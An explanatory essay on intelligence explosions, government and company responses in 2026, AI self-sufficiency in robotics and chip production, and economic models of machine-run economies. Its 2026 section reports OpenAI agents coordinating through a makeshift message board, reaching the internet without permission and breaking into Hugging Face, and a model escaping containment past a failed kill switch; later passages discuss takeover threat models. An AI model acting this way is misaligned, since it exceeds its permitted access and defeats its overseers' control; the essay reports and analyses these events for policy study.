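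The winner has the same reason to break the agreement as it would have had to refuse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very hard. A promise would be more credible if the other side kept some means of enforcing it, and the two propose spreading data centres and the chip industry across several democratic countries.

Reporting duties, agreed thresholds and emergency powers have to be in place before they are needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance might look too modest to justify action. If the explosion never comes, a legislature can repeal most of these measures with little harm done.

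Redistribution can wait longer, in the arithmetic sense that it would take a smaller share of output as the economy grew. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require output 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. This would take about six years in an economy that doubled every year, as Binder thinks a fully automated one could. But people who lost their wages in the first year would need support sooner, and after six years the owners of the machines might have little reason to pay for it.

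New constitutional rules have the same weakness. A country could decide after an intelligence explosion who may command an automated army, but only if whoever already commands it agrees. Control of such an army is probably the hardest thing to reverse. Claims to resources in space could also be very hard to undo if the first claimant became much richer than everyone else. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

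However, MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that starting an explosion *earlier* might make it slower. Faster progress in algorithms now would leave fewer improvements to find later, so a software feedback loop would run short of compute sooner. This could work, but institutions would gain time during the explosion by giving up time before it. The time beforehand matters most for laws and treaties, so this looks like a poor trade unless the preparation has already been done.

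### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues proposed a more detailed programme in September 2026. They want governments to see clearly how far companies have automated AI research, to have the means to redirect or limit an intelligence explosion, and to get society ready for its effects. They argue that governments must prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

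The first priority responds to a gap in the law. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them, and existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of these models in research or don't specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on the share of research contributions that AI produces, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and incidents involving internal systems. Companies would also report how they divide spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate the returns to research. Governments could also place independent auditors inside the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator places inspectors at power plants.

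These reports would have to be frequent, because a regulator reading annual reports could miss an entire rise like the one at Anthropic. By the company's own count, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Governments could steer an intelligence explosion by requiring companies to meet conditions, such as reliable monitoring or a limit on how fast capabilities may increase, before they scale up automated research. Other proposals include the power to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, isolated networks for risky tests, and tools that let rival states check whether each is keeping an agreement. Chan and colleagues also want countries to run war games and to state in advance whether and how they would deter someone else's scale-up. They acknowledge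 that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

The third priority includes emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI, as well as checks on the government's use of AI. Officials might have to use AI systems that follow the law, and citizens' groups would get timely access to AI good enough to detect and contest official misuse.

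Nearly all of this is a list of things to consider, with few numbers. Chan and colleagues concede that even defining an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky. The reporting duties are the easiest to justify because they cost relatively little, would be useful even if progress stayed gradual, and would supply the evidence for activating the other measures.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

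Companies reacted much faster than legislatures do, though not always well. In July, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of this incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety.

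It happened again a month later, on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. By November OpenAI had moved frontier training offline and built a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

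The pause lasted eleven days, about a tenth of METR's doubling time. The new safeguards were in place within about two months of the escape, or roughly half a doubling time. No legislature works that fast. But the August measures hadn't prevented the September escape. The 35 seconds are also counted from when somebody gives the order, which may be long after the trouble starts. And the company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

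OpenAI has since called for rules that all the leading developers would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of several capability thresholds. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how to pass. OpenAI's rationale is that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

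Anthropic's record shows how weak a company's promise can be under that pressure. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, criticised in a public statement on 18 November. Anthropic still has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one, but the threshold no longer comes with a promise to stop. On 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the company announced in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The threshold therefore worked as an early warning, since the company declared that it had been met before seeing the full effect in current models.

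Governments mostly made requests and plans. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave it to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they would restrict access to the findings and add safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. A security agency can evidently act within weeks, without a new law. But the agency made only a request, and it depended on the companies to tell it what they had found. This supports putting mandatory reporting first.

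China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The interim rules of 2023 suggest that China can move quickly once its leaders agree. It is less clear whether it would enforce rules that slowed its own companies while American companies kept advancing rapidly.

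### Using AI to speed up institutions

AI could help institutions respond to the pressure it puts on them. Chan and colleagues recommend bringing AI safely into policy work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for AI forecasters, negotiators and policy advisers. AI systems could draft a bill overnight and check it against every existing statute, or read a hundred thousand public comments.

How much time this saves depends on which steps are slow now. Suppose, purely for illustration, that drafting and analysis took a third of the AI Act's 39 months, and that AI reduced this part to nothing. There would still be about seven doublings during the remaining 26 months of consultation, bargaining and voting. If AI progress also became twice as fast, there would be about fourteen, which is more than in the full 39 months at the original pace.

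Some of the remaining delay is deliberate. An opposition party needs time to find out what is wrong with a bill, and people need notice of a rule before they can fairly be punished for breaking it. Machines could also make more of the decisions, but that would reduce the human influence the rules are supposed to protect. Some smaller obstacles are easier to remove. In 2025, for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. They also doubt that leaders would always take good advice, since politicians already pick human advisers partly for loyalty.

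### Rules that may fit badly

Bostrom and colleagues say regulation can fail in two ways in turbulent times. Governments may rush through bad rules, or good rules may become outdated. Preparing early reduces the first danger and increases the second. The AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer can train an equally capable model with a ninth of the compute, which can fall below the threshold. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

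This is a good argument against writing today's technical details into permanent law, but a much weaker one against agreeing in advance who will decide, on what evidence and with what powers. The AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission adjust the compute threshold without a new law. Emergency powers could expire after a few months unless a legislature renewed them, which would also limit how long a government could use them to favour one company.

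Under a conditional rule, someone has to determine whether the condition has been met. Anthropic itself judged that it had crossed its threshold, and METR could check the underlying acceleration only because Anthropic gave it access. A legislature that chose "half of research labour" as its trigger would currently have to rely on figures from the companies it meant to restrain.

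## When machines could do without human labour

Even if every law came too late, AI systems would still depend on people to mine, build and repair things for them, and those people could refuse. This dependence would end only when machines could do the physical work as well, and Cotra has tried to define that point precisely.

### Cotra's test

Suppose a plague kills every human in early 2036. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls the remaining AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, starting from whatever chips, robots and power stations exist on that day. She thinks AI might reach this point within five years, and is more likely than not to reach it within ten.

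AI systems would need constant repair work just to keep running. Making more copies of themselves would be harder. Planned Obsolescence explains that they could at first do this without building anything, by making their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, further growth would need new chips, buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, the machines would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. A machine population that ran for fifty years on stored spare parts and then stopped would fail the test.

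The test doesn't require the machines to design better successors. Cotra expects they would, but she left out that requirement to keep the threshold low. She chose this milestone partly because misaligned AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves, a point the research group AI Impacts had made earlier.

### Human work in the AI production stack

The stages below follow Cotra's description of the stack.

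| Stage | What it supplies | What people still do there |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Quartz pure enough for semiconductors, from a few specialised mines | Run and repair the mining equipment |
| Wafers | Thin discs of silicon made from the quartz | Tend the furnaces and saws, and trace impurities |
| Lithography | Machines that print circuit patterns on the wafers with light | Design, assemble, install and service the machines |
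| Chips | Finished processors | Adjust each machine's settings, track down defects, and fix breakdowns on the night shift |
| Buildings | Data centres and factories | Most of the construction, wiring and plumbing |
| Power | Electricity | Operate the power stations and maintain the lines |
| Repair | Replacements for whatever breaks | Swap failed parts, climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and crawl through narrow spaces to connect them |

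If everybody disappeared, the stages of making and running chips would fail at very different speeds. A data centre that lost grid power could run on backup generators until the fuel ran out. If quartz mining stopped, it might make no difference for months, because factories later in the supply chain hold stocks. So if robots could keep a power station running, an AI population might last through the first year but still be unable to make any new chips.

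The table also leaves out a lot. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that the chips and energy that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. A chip factory buys chemicals, steel and lorries from thousands of firms, many of which have little reason to automate for AI's sake. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Engineers once used separate methods to automate arithmetic and chess, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from very broad training. She expects physical work to follow a similar path. That is plausible, but her forecast therefore relies on robots that can do thousands of jobs they weren't specifically trained for.

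### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The plague test has only two outcomes, pass or fail. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes how a single sector of the economy could get there by degrees. She defines three thresholds by what would happen to a sector's output if people could no longer work in it:

- **Adequacy:** output stays above zero without people.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people.
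- **Supremacy:** output *rises* without people.

In farming, machines have not reached even adequacy. Without farm workers, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would be zero. Cotra guesses that without the machines, yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because workers and machines depend on each other, so the large loss without machines does not show that they could farm without people.

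This example applies the thresholds to AI research. The numbers are invented, and each row sets the progress that people and AI make together at 100.

| Stage of AI research | Together | AI without people | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 100 | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 110 | 2 |

In the last row, people have become a burden, as they now are in chess. A person teamed with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by accepting every move their program suggests. Cotra's definition of "full automation" of AI research falls between the last two rows. It requires that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, so AI alone would score above 75.

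Cotra thinks AI research has not quite reached adequacy. If teams of agents replaced all the human researchers, she expects they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, and the threshold will be hard to see, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August doesn't show how agents would do without a supervisor, because it counts work that AI completed with high-level human supervision.

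For AI production, suppose factories make 50 million AI chips a year with people and AI working together. They have reached adequacy if they could make 5 million without people. They are at parity if they could make 25 million without people but only 20 million without AI, and at supremacy if removing the people raised output to 55 million.

Adequacy in production would not be enough to pass the plague test. If 100 million chips are in use and a fifth of them fail each year, the machines need 20 million replacements a year. Their numbers would shrink if they made only 5 million chips a year, but could grow if they made 25 million. In this example, self-sufficiency therefore comes a little before parity and long before supremacy.

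Cotra expects research to pass all three thresholds before production passes any. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. The huge AI workforce would then speed up progress so much that supremacy in research could follow within a year. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including physical ones, from a tiny fraction of the data that today's systems need. Reaching the three thresholds in production would then be "mainly a matter of" putting AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. She thinks that by the end, people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result, such as mining ore or launching something into space, and every country would rely wholly on an automated army.

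### Ten years or fifty

Lee disputes the last part of this sequence. He puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at under 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. His median estimate is fifty years.

Lee reasons from products he has covered as a journalist. In about 2020 he saw Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunches across a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Lee also recalls that Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take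 ten to twenty years to get from that prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines.

These cases are good evidence about how long engineering takes when people do it for modest profits, but weaker evidence about Cotra's scenario, in which machines would already be better than people at research and demand for chips would be enormous. Lee also has reasons for caution besides precedents.

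### Brains and hands

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, possibly tens of thousands. Cotra and Lee agree that these robots are not very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra suspects the problem is mostly software, in which case better AI could make many existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Collier mentions an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what human touch does, which would leave robots without that data to learn from.

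Some robots seem to manage without touch. In *Scientific American*'s *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for these robots said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. People had first performed each task hundreds of times by remote control, and the robots' model learned from the recordings.

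Results from autumn 2026 also favour Cotra's view. Not long before, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, and could not control a humanoid without a pretrained controller. Then, in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it could specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to, and that it briefly outranked specialised robot models on one benchmark.

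量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No AI model had managed either before, and 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed. XDOF ran both models on the same tasks, so most of the gain probably came from the software.

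The wider trend is similar. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, measures how much better the best system is than its predecessors. This relative ability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the whole year before. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%, still less than half.

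The tasks that machines still fail at show which abilities they lack. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It made no mistakes when playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

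Specialised robot models have had trouble using their hands as well. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that DeepMind's July 2026 model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four leading general models understood instructions and space better than specialised robot models, but all four handled objects worse than the best specialised model. One of the general models recognised a cooking pot but gripped it clumsily. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so in that case, at least, the robot's body was good enough and the model lacked a piece of common sense.

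Williams reports that Astra also had to pause for seconds to compute its next movement, which is too slow for most robot work, and that the model is far too large to run on board a robot. Roboticists disagree about whether such models will replace specialised ones or mainly help to train them.

Overall, the new results weaken Lee's argument about robot hands. The hands are still poor, but better software is improving them quickly, roughly as Cotra expected.

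### Wear and repair

Lee's second objection is about durability, which the recent tests hardly address. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal minor injuries such as a cut finger.

The number of working robots depends on how long they last as well as how many are built. Suppose, for illustration, that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. In ten years they would have built about 10 million. Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of bodies, so this would probably be enough if the robots lasted. But if each robot worked for only a week and nobody could repair it, only about 100,000 would be working at any moment in the tenth year, even though factories would make more than 5 million that year. Robots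 that build robots could shorten the doubling time, but they would wear out too.

The result changes if robots can repair each other. Suppose a robot runs for a week between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot two days. Robots then spend two days in every seven on repairs, which is a large share of their labour but sustainable. If a repair takes more than seven robot-days, the robots cannot keep even themselves running, let alone a power grid. Judging whether machines could maintain themselves therefore requires knowing the time between breakdowns and the labour per repair. None of the robot tests above measures either, and the Artificial Analysis test uses a simulated humanoid that never wears out.

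Google DeepMind's factory trial comes closer to real work. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the model behind it on 10 November. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

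That is a strong result for a humanoid in a working factory. But Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving. At one attempt a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to deal with any that the robot could not correct itself. The trial also covered only one job in one industry, and did not test whether the robot could repair the conveyor or another Apollo.

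Progress on the other tasks in DeepMind's tests was fast but uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, from the earlier model to the new one, the success rate rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

Politics could also cause a shortage of robots. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that many of the robots such software might run on come from China, and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. Such a ban could delay self-sufficiency in one country without affecting what AI can do.

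Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cotra also sees a route that doesn't depend on robots like today's. Very capable AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had developed small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that this could work but thinks it might take decades. Robot benchmarks can't settle this disagreement, which is about how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could invent new technology.

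### Knowledge that nobody has written down

AI systems that inherited the world's semiconductor factories would struggle to run them, because much of what the workers know is not in any textbook. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories.

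Cotra replies that AI companies will train their systems on this kind of knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She adds that future systems may be good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubted that automating the remaining work in chip factories would be profitable. He said the factories have probably already automated their routine tasks, so replacing the remaining staff would save some salaries but not necessarily produce chips faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, is likely to supply. Collier added that a shortage of trained workers is one of the things holding back new factories in the United States. Lee agreed that companies would therefore try to automate this work.

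Companies have the most reason to record what workers know when a shortage of those workers holds up chip production. They have much less reason to record what workers know at a firm that makes an obscure chemical for the chip industry, yet the plague test requires machines to be able to replace that firm too. The Mercedes-Benz trial offers a little evidence that robots can learn one site's requirements. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of extra training improved the model markedly and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real production line. But sorting brackets is much easier to demonstrate than diagnosing why a chip machine has started to produce faulty wafers.

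### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire a person for the rest. A robot arm fixed to a factory floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and it can do nearly everything if somebody brings it the parts. While combining the arm with a person remains cheapest, few companies will pay for a robot that can do the last 1%.

The number of people this requires depends heavily on whether one person can cover many sites. One percent of an eight-hour shift is about five minutes. If a million sites around the world each need five minutes of human help a day, the total is only about 10,000 full-time jobs. But if each site needs its own person because the sites are hours apart, the total is a million people. Lee's example is a mine in Chile that supplies some essential material, where the person who can do the job has to be on site.

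This accounts for much of the gap between their estimates. Cotra suggested that an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the leftover tasks. Lee thought the number would be far higher, probably in the tens of millions, because modern production needs so many inputs from so many places. They roughly agree about the present. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she would like somebody to map the whole stack and work out how many people, machines and power stations it needs.

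For most purposes this number matters more than the date it reaches zero. Suppose 20 million workers are needed now and the number halves every year. After fifteen years, about 600 would still be needed. If their jobs took machines another thirty years to learn, full self-sufficiency would be 45 years away, close to Lee's median, but workers would have lost nearly all their bargaining power thirty years earlier. An owner, a government or an AI system that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep most of an economy going, including food, schools and wages, and has to worry about strikes. One that needs only 600 can pay them extremely well, choose them for loyalty or keep them under guard. Cotra makes the same point about AI takeover, arguing that a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough once the number is in the hundreds or thousands.

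Six hundred engineers with rare skills could still stop production by resigning together, so a useful count would separate jobs almost anyone could do from those that take years to learn.

Cotra expects a confusing period before machines become fully self-sufficient. Robots would be nearly everywhere, but people would still do odd jobs throughout the production process, and nobody would be sure whether the machines could keep running without them. Governments would find it hard to say afterwards when that period had ended, but they could start counting the people who work in that process now.

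## How an economy could run for machines

The economist Anton Korinek (2018) argues in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* that an economy needs buyers, but machines can absorb its output as well as people can. He rejects as a fallacy the view that an automated economy must either share its output widely or collapse because people without wages can't buy much.

### Who would buy the output

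Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary, argues in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026) that AI companies need a public with money to spend. AI deals came to about $3.2 trillion in the first half of 2026, and he asks who will buy AI products if AI destroys millions of jobs. If the companies' leaders recognise that need, as he hopes, they might accept measures such as a public fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays every citizen a dividend.

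Reich is right about firms that sell to households. If wages fall, a restaurant chain loses customers however cheaply robots can cook. But firms also sell to each other. If households spend $100 billion less on cars and AI companies spend $100 billion more on chips and power stations, total demand stays the same and only the mix of goods changes.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divides American spending in 2018 between people and machines. Household consumption, which sustains people, was 68% of GDP. Investment, which sustains and multiplies machines, was 18%, and government spending, which serves both, was 17%. (The total is above 100% because the country imported more than it exported.) The split is crude, because investment includes new houses, which are for people, while much of what firms spend on running their machines counts as a business cost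 and isn't included in the 18%. Still, it is arithmetically possible for machines' share to rise to 80% while household consumption falls.

This weakens Reich's appeal to self-interest. A company that sells chips to other automated companies doesn't need a prosperous public, so the case for sharing the gains has to rest on something other than its need for human customers.

The economist Laurence Kotlikoff makes a stronger version of the objection, about saving instead of shopping. *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* describes a model he built with three colleagues, in which young people save part of their wages and old people spend everything they own before they die. Better software causes a boom at first. Later, programmers have to compete with the code that earlier programmers left behind, and their wages fall. The next generation saves less, so the economy has less capital, and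 output can end up lower than if the software had never improved.

Kotlikoff's slump depends on the owners of capital spending it in old age. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study owners who keep saving. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and "artificial labour" (AI and robots that do people's work) can pay for further automation without workers' savings.

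Suppose, with invented numbers, that further automation takes $20 billion of investment a year, owners save half of their income and workers save a tenth. If output is $100 billion and wages are $70 billion, owners save $15 billion and workers $7 billion, so automation still relies on workers' savings. If wages drop to $50 billion, owners save $25 billion and can pay for all of it. They would save the same amount if output fell to $90 billion and wages to $40 billion. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can help finance further automation even when it lowers total output, because it moves income to people who save more of it.

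Which model fits better depends on what owners do with their money. Kotlikoff sees little evidence that older generations in rich countries save for the sake of younger ones. But a company doesn't have to sell its assets to fund a retirement, and if it reinvests its profits, it can keep buying machines for as long as its shareholders allow.

### Korinek's symmetric model

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects they invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both as absorbing resources, supplying labour and changing in number. In an interview with the Darden School of Business, he compared a person's food to a machine's electricity. Absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness, so the model makes no assumption about whether machines want or feel anything.

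Total output is

Y = F(A_h · L_h, A_m · L_m, T)

L_h is the amount of human labour and L_m the amount of machine labour. A_h and A_m are how productive each is. T is anything useful that nobody can make more of, such as land or a limited energy supply, and F is the technology that combines all three into goods. People absorb some of the output and machines the rest:

X_h + X_m = Y

A third equation, N′ = G(x) · N, gives the size of each population in the next period. N is the number of people or machines now, x is the amount each absorbs, and G is the growth factor that this amount allows. If x just covers upkeep, G is 1 and the population stays constant. If machines absorb more than their upkeep, their number grows and the extra machines need more chips and energy, so machine demand can take the place of human consumption.

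Korinek's "absorption frontier" consists of every combination of human and machine populations that the economy could sustain indefinitely. In an example with invented numbers and his simplest production function, output is the square root of total labour, landowners receive half of all income, and each unit of labour, human or machine, needs one unit of output a year. One unit of human labour stands for 100 million people. Without machines, the land supports 100 million people, because one unit of labour produces the one unit of output it needs.

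Now add machines. If each does 1.5 times as much work as a person, the first machine adds only 0.75 units of output and uses up one, so it leaves less for people. If each does three times as much, the first adds 1.5 units and leaves half a unit over. In this second case, the frontier includes these combinations:

| People's share of land income | People (millions) | Machines (millions) | Human wage as a share of upkeep |
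|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 112.5 | 37.5 | 33% |
| 31% | 50 | 212 | 19% |
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 17% |

In the top row, machines help people, since the land now supports 12.5 million more of them. But even in this row, people's wages cover only a third of what they need, and the rest comes from the land they own. The bottom row has no people. Its 300 million machines produce 300 million units of output and use all of it, so every market clears and there is no shortage of demand.

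Ownership matters even more when machines are more productive. If each machine did thirty times a person's work and the population stayed at 100 million, people who owned all the land could live on about seven and a half times their upkeep. Their wages alone would cover about a thirtieth of that upkeep.

The bottom row shows that a machine-only economy is possible if machines can physically do all the work. It doesn't show that such an economy is likely, because the frontier only shows which outcomes are sustainable. Korinek says the outcome depends on who controls resources. Machines could gain resources within the market by being more productive or more patient, or outside it through superior intelligence or force.

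### Competition for energy

A simpler example shows how the market route could hurt people. Suppose one unit of energy keeps one worker, human or machine, going for a year. In that time, a person makes goods worth 1 and a machine makes goods worth 3. The energy supply is fixed, and machines are cheap to build.

If a unit of energy costs 2, anyone who runs a machine on it makes a profit of 1. More people then buy machines and bid for energy, which raises the price until it is close to 3 and the profit disappears. A person who works all year still earns 1, and nobody has stolen from them, but their pay now buys only about a third of the energy they need to live.

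A person who owns two units of energy a year can live on one and sell the other for goods worth 3, three times what they could earn by working. So in this economy, people's welfare depends on what they own and hardly at all on how well they work.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, applies this kind of reasoning to AGI, meaning AI that can replace human workers in every task. He expects scarcity to arrive in two stages. At first, AI systems might multiply faster than the railways and factories they work with, so each extra worker, human or machine, would add less. In the long run, people and machines can build more factories but not more land, and technology can't improve forever. He calculates that 30,000 years of productivity growth at 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, a number far larger than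 the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A common reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage in whatever work they are least bad at compared with machines. Barnett accepts this but points out that it makes trade worthwhile without guaranteeing that it pays enough to live on. In the energy example, people can always find work, but their wage buys only a third of what they need.

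He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are guesses, and scarce land may lower wages more slowly than they imply. If natural resources earn a constant 5% of income, doubling both labour and capital lowers wages by 3.4%. Ten doublings would lower them by 29%, and fairly modest improvements in technology could make up for that. Wages fall much further if nothing can replace the scarce resource, as in the energy example, because its share of income then rises as it gets scarcer.

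Wages could also hold up if machines take over work slowly. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat wages as the result of a race between automation and the building of new capital. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. Barnett himself mentions customers who prefer human workers and laws that protect human jobs. He is also broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity. They would then depend on whoever controls those payments.

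Korinek shows that if machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and numbers eventually shrink towards zero unless at least one of three things holds:

- People keep all the income from land and other scarce resources, so machines get no more than their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human necessities.
- Machines can't do without something that only human labour can produce.

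Only the first depends solely on institutions. The second looks doubtful as long as farms and data centres both need land and energy. The third would end once machines became self-sufficient.

### Machines that make more machines

People might own everything and still lose the benefit of it if they can't tell what their machines are doing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity and can unplug any machine. Each machine makes copies of itself, software included, and then uses its remaining output to make goods for people. Machines wear out after one round, so the ideal machine makes exactly one replacement.

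Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself and slightly fewer goods. If buyers can't tell the two types apart, both get the same price and electricity, and the faulty type gains 1% on the normal type each generation. Starting from one machine in a million, it would make up half the machines after about 1,400 generations. Types that make even more copies could then displace it in the same way. As machines multiply, each gets less of the fixed electricity supply, until it can produce only its own replacement. Human consumption is then zero, even though no machine broke a rule or wanted to survive.

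Perfect transparency removes the problem because every type of machine can then have its own price. Machines that make too many copies become worthless, and so do the copies. A firm running one would use electricity to make copies it couldn't sell, so firms switch these machines off and the type dies out.

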